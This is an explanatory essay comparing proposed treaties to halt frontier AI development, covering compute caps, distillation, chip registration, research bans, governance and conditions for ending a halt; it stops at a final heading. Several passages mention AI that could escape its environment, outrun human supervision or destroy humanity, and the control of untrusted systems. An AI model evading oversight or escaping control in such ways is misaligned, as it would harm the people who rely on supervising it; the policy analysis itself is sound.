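Twelve months was a very short time for an arms-control agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed START in 1991. They already knew how to count missiles, and each had long accepted that the other's weapons could destroy it. In 2023 governments had not agreed on how to count training runs or on whether large ones threatened anyone's survival. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which AI company staff were still asking for internationally coordinated tools to slow development.

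## Why did a limit on training runs come to look too narrow?

Suppose governments had begun negotiating a compute cap in 2023 and taken nine years to finish, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with START. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2032 would be as capable as one trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2023. That is 40 times the estimated compute used to train Grok 4.

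Most drafters knew that methods would improve, so they planned to lower their caps over time. Abilities that do not come from a large training run were a harder problem. Developers can add abilities to a model after training or copy them from a stronger existing model, and a limit on the size of a single run does not cover much of either.

### How quickly do better methods erode a cap?

If methods improve by a constant factor each year, then

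years until a run at the cap matches an older, larger run = log(older run ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP matches an older run of 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), or after 1.3 years if efficiency improves sixfold each year.

The threefold figure that MIRI used in setting its thresholds comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They examined language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their range was five to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold improvement per year. MIRI suspected that the recent trend was faster but gave no number for it.

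The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, used a lower rate. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), he cited a finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition had fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable general systems, he wrote, a compute limit would not be useful for very long.

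| Yearly improvement in methods | Years for a 10^24 run to match an older 10^25 run | Years to match an older 5 × 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 3.5 |

So a cap 500 times below the largest run of mid-2025 might keep new models below that level for a decade or for less than four years. Even these figures are uncertain, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and an ability such as writing software may improve at a different rate. The cap could also change the rate. Companies that could not build larger models would have more reason to look for efficient ones, as Hwang warned in 2018, but fewer large experiments to learn from.

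Progress may not come at a smooth rate. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that a new model design can make any threshold irrelevant. Forecasts of what a given amount of compute could achieve would have failed after 2012, when convolutional networks transformed image recognition. She expects another sudden change because today's networks learn inefficiently. They are trained on common and rare examples equally often, and much of the benefit of a larger model goes into learning the rare ones. Heim and Koessler instead expect compute to lose its meaning gradually. A yearly treaty conference might keep up with gradual change, but a sudden change would leave the cap far too high until the parties agreed on a new one.

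As costs fall, far more people could afford to break a limit on training runs. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million in 2024. The amount of computation a dollar could buy was doubling every 2.1 years. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in methods, this would cut the cost of a given ability about 4.2-fold a year. After three years, the same ability would cost less than $100,000.

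### What can a developer add after pre-training?

Work done after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. With such work, a model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one pre-trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP but not improved afterward, and the upper figure is about what GPT-4 took.

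Hooker describes several ways to get such gains. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and have a program pick the best. It can search a collection of documents, use other software, or read a whole book supplied with the question. She points out that a user could supply sensitive biological data in the same way without changing the model's training compute.

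Heim and Koessler knew about these gains and still recommended counting only pre-training compute. The known scaling laws related performance to pre-training compute, so there was no comparable evidence for a combined total. Fine-tuning also usually added little compute. The most they knew of was about 14 per cent of the pre-training amount, except for a small robotics model that used twice as much compute for fine-tuning as for pre-training.

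This was reasonable in 2024 but is now outdated. From late 2024, OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Aguirre reports that o1 scored 78 per cent and o3 scored 88 on a test of doctoral-level science questions, while the earlier GPT-4o scored 56 and human experts averaged 70. In 2025, xAI described the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4 as on the scale of pre-training. A count that left out reinforcement learning on that scale would miss a large part of the training run.

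Their practical objection to remeasuring every fine-tuned model is still sound, but a rule could ignore small changes and count large ones. MIRI's agreement does roughly this for existing models by setting a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training.

Even a limit that counts all training compute, however low, doesn't restrict inference, the computation a model does to produce answers. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it writes 100,000 tokens in all, most of them intermediate reasoning, it uses 100 times as much compute and may answer a much harder question correctly.

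The same applies to the number of copies. Aguirre estimated that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second to produce text as fast as a person thinks. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second, could run about 330 copies at that speed. Aguirre thought that many highly capable systems, working in parallel at high speed and sharing what they learned, would probably far exceed human ability together, even if none of them was superhuman alone.

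### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Because the teacher has already been trained, the student can reach a given level of capability with much less training compute. Companies do this routinely because small models are cheaper to run, so an inspector could not treat distillation itself as a sign of cheating.

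Hooker's evidence that small models were catching up comes mainly from a public leaderboard. The best average score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years, through distillation, better data and other improvements. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the real gain may be smaller.

She also notes that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon 180B. The difference in size exaggerates the saving in compute, because Meta trained its small model on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of Falcon's compute, though the model had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters. Even so, the cap of 10^24 FLOP in Miotti's 2023 treaty would have banned Falcon and allowed the better model.

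Distillation matters especially for treaties that leave existing models in use. A company could spend 10^23 FLOP training a student model on the answers of a teacher that took 5 × 10^26, and a regulator who counted only the new run would record one five-thousandth of the teacher's compute. A student usually remains weaker than its teacher, so distillation alone is a poor route to superintelligence, but it can readily spread abilities that were once confined to a few companies. That spread is a serious problem if existing models are already close to dangerous.

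### Is compute still good enough as a filter?

Hooker concluded that compute thresholds, as governments had written them, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her best example is the threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models in President Biden's executive order. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid this threshold by making sure that biological sequences were less than half of the training data.

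She found the measure poorly specified. Some models send each question to only a few of their specialised parts, and the rules did not specify whether to count the training of every part. They also did not address products that combine several models, none of which need be powerful alone. And they treated two models with the same FLOP count the same, even if only one had had safety training.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified real challenges but had misjudged what thresholds are for. They agree that the links from compute to error, from error to ability and from ability to risk are all loose, so they defend compute only as an initial filter. European law similarly places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, even though a large platform isn't necessarily harmful. Compute is also much harder to game than a benchmark score, because a developer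 who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

That defence does not cover a ban, however. Heim and Koessler hold that a cruder measure should trigger lighter and less final duties, and that stricter duties should have a higher threshold. The treaty drafters instead attached the strictest duty, a ban, to a much lower threshold than the reporting rules use. They accepted the crude measure because they had no better one to use before training.

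Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to catch a set percentage of new models, combined with an index of several other measures. Later work supports the adjusting threshold for reporting rules. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would instead catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, by their median forecast. They fitted their forecast to data from 2017 to 2023 and assumed that no law would change what companies built.

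This fix would not work for a ban. A ceiling tied to the largest training run would rise whenever someone trained a larger model, allowing the growth the ban was meant to stop.

A fixed cap would still slow progress considerably. Training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the combined gain is twelvefold a year, or about 1,700-fold over three years. With compute frozen, the three-year gain would be 27-fold. This assumes that methods would improve just as fast under a cap, and nobody knows whether they would. MIRI's drafters did not want to allow even that much growth, so they added restrictions on research and chips.

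### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre proposed limiting how fast a model runs as well as its training compute. In 2023 he wanted to stop at about the level of GPT-4, which he put at 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for running at human speed. He derived the speed from leaked figures showing that GPT-4 used 560 trillion operations per token, and from an estimate that humans think at about seven tokens a second.

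He wrote that the next model, or the one after it, might be the first that people could not control. He expected the race to be harder to interrupt later, and thought a company that had spent a fortune on a system would be under great pressure to use it. MIRI later made a similar argument for a margin of safety.

The speed limit exists because people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that works far faster than they do. Aguirre compares the supervisor to a chief executive whose entire staff works at 100 times the executive's speed. A training cap does not address this problem, because faster chips can speed up a model without further training.

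In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), Aguirre set much higher starting values:

| | Reporting begins | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Speed while running | 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The training limit was larger than any run completed at the time and 1,000 times MIRI's later cap. Aguirre now wanted the caps mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He thought only a very low limit could also prevent dangerous AGI, and he relied instead on strict legal liability and licensing to prevent it. Both caps could be lowered if algorithms improved or raised if developers could guarantee safety.

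The speed limit is looser than it first appears. At 10^20 FLOP per second, the original GPT-4 could produce text about 25,000 times as fast as a person thinks. According to Aguirre, newer reasoning systems need hundreds or thousands of times more computing speed to match human performance. For a system that needs 1,000 times as much as GPT-4, the limit would allow about 25 times human speed. Like the training cap, the speed limit also weakens as models become more efficient. By 2025, Aguirre could cite a model comparable to GPT-4 that needed only about a tenth of the computing speed.

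Aguirre's counting rules deal more directly with the gaps in a training cap. The total for any output includes every computation that could have changed it, from preparing the data to writing the answer. Fine-tuning adds to the original model's total, and a distilled model's total includes its teacher's. A student model trained with 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model would count as 5.01 × 10^26, just over half the limit. In 2023, Dalrymple had proposed counting the computation used for earlier models. Aguirre thanked him in an essay that year for his thoughts on computation limits, so Dalrymple probably had some influence on the rules.

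The rules would be difficult to apply. Text from chatbots is all over the internet, and the total for a model trained on it might include the compute of every chatbot that wrote some of it. Aguirre stops the count wherever a person has made a significant change, but an inspector would have to decide what is significant. He also leaves out trial models that people discard, so a company could train 50 models just below the limit and keep the best.

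Speed is no easier to define. Aguirre's rules would count 1,000 copies of a model together if they were working on one answer, but not if they were serving unrelated users. A power meter would show the same reading in both cases. He would therefore build the limits into the hardware. Chips could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would restrict the size of a cluster, or to stop working unless a remote authority kept renewing their permission.

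Aguirre believed the relevant chips already had the features needed for a first version. Baker and colleagues were less confident in such features a few months later. Aguirre expected both caps to become harder to maintain as hardware got cheaper, and accepted that governments might eventually have to regulate by risk or capability instead.

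## What did the drafts of 2024 and 2025 keep, add and drop?

Aguirre tried to fix the weaknesses of a training cap with stricter counting and a second cap. In its two drafts of 2025, MIRI instead added controls on the chips that could be used to break the cap and on the research that would make it obsolete. It also dropped Miotti's ban on possessing and using models that already exceed the cap. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti helped to write, appeared between his treaty and MIRI's drafts and tried to forbid dangerous kinds of AI directly.

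### How the three texts are built

*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and Bilge co-wrote in October 2024, is a policy plan without treaty articles. Its Safety phase would hold off superintelligence for 20 years, its Stability phase would build lasting international coordination, and its Flourishing phase would develop powerful AI that stays under human control. In the Safety phase, nobody may build an AI that improves other AIs, can break out of its environment, has abilities nobody can bound in advance, or reaches superhuman level at general tasks. The drafters said they had found no other comprehensive plan, so Miotti evidently did not consider his own treaty comprehensive.

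The annotated treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, appeared in September 2025 and has 15 articles. The first three state its purpose, define terms and create an International Superintelligence Agency. Article IV limits training. The next three cover where AI chips are, who makes them and what they are used for, and two more restrict research. The remaining six cover inspections, disputes, action against violators, tests of new models, amendments and withdrawal. Its drafters call it illustrative and admit they are not well versed in international law.

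MIRI's November agreement follows the September draft's order and repeats much of its wording, but replaces the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues add their reasons, a guide to finding hidden chips, and a plan for introducing the agreement in stages. The September drafters had advised against starting with smaller steps because they thought the situation was already out of hand. Scher and colleagues want the same full halt, but they concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign, so their plan begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

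MIRI's two drafts are close enough in form to Miotti's treaty for a comparison by provision:

| | Miotti, November 2023 | Annotated treaty, September 2025 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Developing, possessing or using models above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI; superintelligence | Training above 10^24 FLOP; superintelligence | Same as September |
| Monitored | Developers above 10^21 FLOP must show safeguards | States report runs above 10^22 FLOP; 30 days' silence means approval | American and Chinese inspectors approve runs above 10^22 FLOP in writing |
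| AI chips | States report large concentrations | States register clusters faster than 16 H100s and gather them in declared sites | Same, with possible limits on yearly chip production |
| Research | No restriction | An agency classes five kinds as controlled or banned | Restricted; monitored runs may use only approved techniques |
| Existing models | Illegal above 10^24 FLOP | Legal to use; further training capped at 10^23 FLOP | Same as September |
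| First members | Any two states | No rule | United States and China |
| Who decides | A yearly conference, perhaps later an agency | A council of 15 states, mostly by majority | United States and China, each with a veto |

The September treaty omits Miotti's requirements for emergency drills, a hotline between leaders and a promise to negotiate over sharing the benefits of safe AI, but it expands his single sentence on whistleblowers into a page of rules. States would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and contracts that forbid an employee to report a violation would have no force.

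### What would a violation look like?

Miotti's treaty limits training compute and also bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name. To apply the ban by name, someone would have to decide when a system had reached human level, and governments could argue about that for years.

MIRI's drafts ban only superintelligence by name, but their definition of it is even harder to test. It covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafts avoid this problem with a legal presumption. If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the parties assume that the aim was to build a superintelligence, so inspectors have to prove only that the run took place.

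The drafts also close some of the gaps in earlier caps by defining a training run broadly. The definition includes reinforcement learning and training in which a model improves by playing against itself. Any further work on the parameters of an older model counts as post-training and falls under the lower limit.

Permission for smaller runs became much harder to get between September and November. Under the September treaty, a state sends the agency the training code and an estimate of the compute, and the run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, a period it can extend. Under the November agreement, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. If a university in Brazil wanted to train a medical model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about five weeks' work for 16 H100 chips, either inspector could stop it unless the coalition had already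 made an exception for medical AI.

The November text adds a whitelist of approved techniques, and inspectors would also check the code against it. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research, so inspectors could enforce the research rules by looking at the training runs they already have access to.

### Why did the drafters turn to chips?

Both MIRI drafts regulate any group of chips with more than 16 times the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, if the chips share a site or a fast connection or run the same job. Miotti had left "large concentrations" of hardware undefined. States would have 120 days to locate all such clusters, bring them into declared sites and submit a register with serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified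 its destruction.

The limit of 16 chips is twice what the book calls clearly safe. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. They expect intelligence services to find sites with 100,000 chips easily, and probably sites with 10,000 too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Even if chips had to be "gathered", those in large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, as long as inspectors had access. A company with 40 chips in an office might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could rely on its constitutional power to take private property for public use, with compensation.

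Scher and colleagues argue against tracking only new chips, a cheaper plan that assumes these will soon far outnumber the old ones. They say the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, whatever their share of the total. If a country hid 50,000 chips while the world's factories produced 10 million monitored ones, the hidden chips would equal only 0.5 per cent of the monitored number. But if each had a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and ran at 40 per cent utilisation, together they would perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach the cap in about 14 hours.

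Voluntary declarations would not solve the problem either, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding something. Inspectors also cannot yet monitor chips securely from a distance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. Once chips with these mechanisms were in use, states might no longer need to gather them.

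Gathering chips also makes it easier to stop a state that breaks the agreement, because other states know which sites to watch and disable. The November agreement goes further here than the September treaty. Its council could limit yearly chip production to keep countries from stockpiling chips and then leaving. Verification could also include a way to switch chips off remotely.

Inspectors at the declared sites would have to tell training from inference, which is running a finished model. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so an operator could install slow cables that would still let the site run models for users but make large training runs impractical. If inspectors still could not be sure, the operator would have to turn the chips off. The cable method is simple, but it would fail if researchers learned to train large models over slow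 connections.

### Why restrict research?

Training methods of that kind are on the September treaty's list of restricted research. The list covers:

- better methods for making frontier models
- training across distant sites or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

An international office would classify each activity as Controlled, meaning researchers could continue under monitoring, or Banned. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or host banned research. Each state would need a domestic agency to explain the rules, punish violations and receive reports from researchers who accidentally made a forbidden discovery. To check compliance, international officials could interview researchers, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

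In the main text of their paper, Scher and colleagues start somewhat more narrowly. They would first restrict certain research related to machine learning, and extend the rules to other approaches if those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea. Their case for a ban begins with the compute needed for a given ability, which falls by a factor of three each year. After three years of such progress, the largest unmonitored cluster could do in 27 days what had once taken it two years. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

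Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary improvement. A similar jump could undermine the agreement with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that monitoring them would be useless.

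The argument for restricting research is sound if capabilities must be held still for decades. It is much weaker for a short pause, because a cap well below the frontier leaves some room for algorithms to improve. The research restrictions therefore follow from how long MIRI wants the halt to last.

*A Narrow Path* had dealt with part of this problem by forbidding AI systems to improve other AI systems. To spare ordinary software, it applied the rule only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written as code by people. In the discussion under *A Narrow Path*, one reader pointed out that this definition covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. Another thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres would not stop algorithms from improving. MIRI's research rules address that weakness, though MIRI did not necessarily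 take the idea from the discussion.

Whether governments could enforce such rules depends partly on how many people can do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute. The September treaty's notes cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. Both figures describe people who can make progress at the frontier. Far more people can apply a method once somebody has published it, so a single leak could do lasting damage.

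The drafts' main precedents are nuclear. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information about nuclear weapons, which was classified from the moment somebody thought of it, a doctrine known as "born secret". In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech. The comparison is also imperfect in practice, because bomb research began in secret government laboratories, while many of the methods behind modern AI are in published papers.

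The September notes suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also mention a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work.

Watching researchers will not be enough if AI systems can do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues recognise this, and say that a halt that began after AI systems gained this ability would need more invasive controls on how people use existing models.

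### Why may people keep using existing models?

MIRI's drafts would let people keep running any model that exists when the rules take effect, however much compute was used to train it. One reason is that nobody can recall downloaded copies.

The permission also makes the agreement more attractive, because member states could keep running AI services on supervised chips, while states outside would lose access to new chips. It also makes inspection easier. Scher and colleagues think it is much simpler to tell whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

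All of this depends on a judgement that existing models are safe enough. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, such models did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence through inference. But the permission would cover whatever models exist when the agreement takes effect, including any trained long after August 2025, so governments would have to make the judgement again before signing.

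The starting date also gives developers a reason to train as much as they can before the agreement takes effect, especially if that happens months after signature. A company that finished a 10^27 FLOP run the day before could keep using the model, but finishing the run a day later would break the law. Miotti's stricter ban avoids this problem, because a model from a last-minute run would become illegal along with the rest.

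Some people would also find MIRI's plan too permissive because it allows AI chips to remain. A country could leave the agreement and train a dangerous model before others had time to react. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be safer, but they rely on monitoring and enforcement instead because they wanted to preserve the benefits of current AI and thought a more permissive agreement had a better chance politically.

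### Which states come first, and who decides?

Any two states could have brought Miotti's treaty into force, while the September treaty has no rule on entry into force. In November, Scher and colleagues proposed starting with the United States and China. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries, if not enforced elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another developer reached the frontier. They therefore want nearly every other state to join, and expect American and Chinese influence to bring most of them in.

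Taiwan is a special case because its factories make most of the world's AI chips, but its political status makes it difficult to admit as an ordinary member. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

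The September treaty has a United Nations-style council, with seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council and for ten states elected to two-year terms. A quorum is two-thirds of the council, so the ten elected members could meet without any of the permanent five. Six of them could then approve a permanent change to the FLOP limits. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept that.

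The November agreement removes the risk by reducing the council to those two countries and giving each a veto. Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can adapt the rules faster. They cite the IAEA's Board of Governors as their model, but that board has 35 members and is much more like the September council. Article III also requires consensus for a short-notice inspection, so on its face either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

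Under the November draft, the United States and China would compensate for a weak central body by checking on each other. In the September treaty, the agency keeps what it learns about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. In the November draft, the coalition's technical staff pass that information to the two governments. Each would get better evidence about its rival, but companies in every other member state would have to let two foreign governments study their training runs.

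The budget article in the November text also drops the September treaty's provision for voluntary contributions to AI safety research, though MIRI wants the halt to make time for that research.

### Who borrowed from whom?

*A Narrow Path* clearly descends from MAGIC and TAISC, since Miotti, who had helped design MAGIC, and Bilge, who had led TAISC, both helped write it. It includes a joint project called GUARD, and one reader described the approach as a kind of Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. Miotti had thus returned to the idea of a permitted laboratory a year after leaving it out of his treaty. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, he named superintelligence as the key threat the plan addresses. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) describe *A Narrow Path* as its own comprehensive policy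 proposal.

MIRI's drafts draw on a different source, Yudkowsky's essay of March 2023, which already called for tracking chips and lowering the compute ceiling over time. The September treaty came out with his book, and MIRI published the November one. The drafts are milder than the essay in one important respect, because they let large clusters keep running existing models, while Yudkowsky wanted to shut them all down.

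The link between the September and November drafts is the best documented. Aaron Scher had presented the treaty plan that August in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and named the forthcoming book as a core motivation. The November paper cites the book and acknowledges comments from Soares. Its preamble and most of its definitions repeat the September text almost word for word. One passage of commentary refers to an "International Superintelligence Agency", which the November agreement no longer creates. The main stylistic change is that the present tense mostly replaces "shall". Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for binding duties, so the agreement sounds softer than the treaty even where its rules are stricter.

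Much less connects MIRI's drafts with Miotti's treaty. Akash Wasil, who collaborated with Miotti on the treaty, posted its text online in 2023 and invited others to strengthen it and describe the compute limits in more detail. MIRI did both, but the main reference list of the November paper includes only the MAGIC paper, not the treaty or *A Narrow Path*.

Some of the wording is nevertheless very similar, though this is better evidence of common sources than of copying. Miotti's treaty and MIRI's September treaty both call for conferences in Geneva to review whether "the purposes of the Preamble" are being realised, and both have a "supreme interests" clause on withdrawal. Both sets of drafters acknowledge using the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where these phrases originate. Both treaties also define AI as including systems that perform tasks under "varying and unpredictable" conditions or learn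 from experience. Scher and colleagues credit their definition to a 2025 Senate bill on AI whistleblowers, which came too late for Miotti to have used, but an American defence act for 2019 already contained the phrase.

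## When was the halt supposed to end?

MIRI's halt could last for decades, so someone would eventually have to decide when it was safe to resume. The March 2023 calls left that decision open. The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and Yudkowsky gave no end date. Later drafters specified who would decide, what standard of proof they would apply, or both. Other researchers wanted training to continue until a model failed a safety test, so they needed rules for both starting and ending a halt.

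### Experts, evidence and time

Dalrymple's rules of July 2023 would relax the ban in two ways. First, a supermajority of his expert board and every party could together lift it for one training run at a time, so any single government could refuse. Second, the threshold would rise daily without any proof of safety. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent a day, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^26 in about 12.6 years, unless the board lowered it after an advance in methods.

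The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) would let an international agency lift the moratorium threshold if the agency acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Miotti and Wasil had set almost the same test for MAGIC a month earlier, and the wording almost certainly carried over, since Miotti worked on both texts. The earlier plan required world leaders to have the evidence too, but the treaty leaves the decision to the agency. The agency would also do the research on controlling powerful AI, so it would be judging its own results.

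Read literally, the treaty's exit clause lifts the compute threshold but not the separate ban on human-level AI and superintelligence in Article II, so states would still have to prohibit the systems that the agency had found safe. Nobody could use the clause if the parties never created the agency.

*A Narrow Path* combines 20 years without superintelligence with a scientific programme. The 20 years are a target for how long the measures should work, not an expiry date. In the last phase, scientists would develop a "metrology of intelligence", meaning reliable ways to measure it, and methods for engineering AI that is safe by design. Such measurements could matter a great deal for ending a compute cap, because governments could then limit a model's abilities directly instead of its training compute.

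### MIRI's terms

The September 2025 treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is "of unlimited duration". A majority of its council could raise the FLOP limits, so allowing larger training runs would be fairly easy. Permitting superintelligence would be extremely hard, however good the evidence of safety, because the ban on it is the treaty's primary purpose and changing that takes an amendment, which a single state could defeat by objecting. The parties would review the treaty every three years. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, so leaving would not free it to do large training runs.

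In the November agreement, Scher and colleagues say the halt should last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the details open but suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should have years of success solving problems in their field, and there should be an established consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and development should take place within a globally monitored project. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability.

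Every added condition could prolong the halt. Suppose researchers solved alignment in 15 years but governments still had no answer to mass unemployment. Leaders who had made solving both a condition for ending the halt would have to continue it or drop the unemployment condition. The United States and China each hold a veto, which makes a longer halt more likely because either could keep the limits in place after everybody else wanted them lifted. A government would have a reason to use its veto if it expected its rival to pull ahead once the limits ended.

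### Consensus and consent

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it.

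In 2023 the institute had asked for a pause of at least six months, but now it wanted a ban with no fixed end. The ban was also narrower, because it covered only superintelligence rather than all models more powerful than GPT-4. The statement gives no compute limit, so a government would still need a way to recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded.

The second condition goes beyond safety. Even if every expert trusted a system, it would remain illegal if the public did not want it. Neither condition specifies who would judge whether it had been met. There is clearly no consensus now. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But a government would eventually have to decide whether a 5 per cent chance was low enough, or 1 per cent, and whose opinions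 counted.

| Text | Condition for ending the halt |
|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months, with no rule for what follows |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | None stated |
| Dalrymple, July 2023 | For each run, approval by a supermajority of experts and by every party |
| Miotti, November 2023 | "Compelling evidence", as judged by an agency that does not exist yet |
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | At least 20 years, then a science of measuring and controlling AI |
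| Annotated treaty, September 2025 | Majority vote to raise the limits; no objections to an amendment on superintelligence |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | A record of success in alignment, consensus on methods, controls on misuse, a monitored project |

### Could anyone meet these conditions?

Yudkowsky's objection that nobody could learn from a first failure with a superhuman AI applies to all the conditions that require evidence of safety. Scher and colleagues conclude that future alignment researchers would have only one chance to find out whether their methods carry over from weaker systems. Even a track record of many years would thus come entirely from those weaker systems. It would be useful evidence, particularly if the methods had kept working as capabilities rose, but not the direct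 test that engineers normally want.

Some researchers think a much shorter halt would be enough, because AI systems could do most of the safety research. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris hope that close control will let them get useful work even from systems they do not trust. In their plan, AI systems might do ten years' worth of humanity's research in one year. At that rate, the 20 years in *A Narrow Path* would shrink to two.

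Scher and colleagues admit that a sufficiently cautious developer might succeed this way, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. The plan also requires systems that either have the right goals or can be controlled when they don't, and it would be hard to be confident of either.

Critics of a long halt answer that waiting is risky too. Governments change over 30 years, and a country might abandon the agreement at a bad moment. Restrictions on AI research could also slow the safety research that everybody was waiting for. MIRI's supporters think the governing body could handle this by approving a large experiment when independent scientists agreed that safety work could not continue without it. That seems reasonable, but if the body approved every plausible request, the world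 would be back to gradual development under supervision.

In July 2026, six writers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, openly proposed slowing AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. If development slows but never stops, someone has to decide at each step whether to take the next one, rather than declare on a particular day that the danger is over.

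### Train until a test says stop

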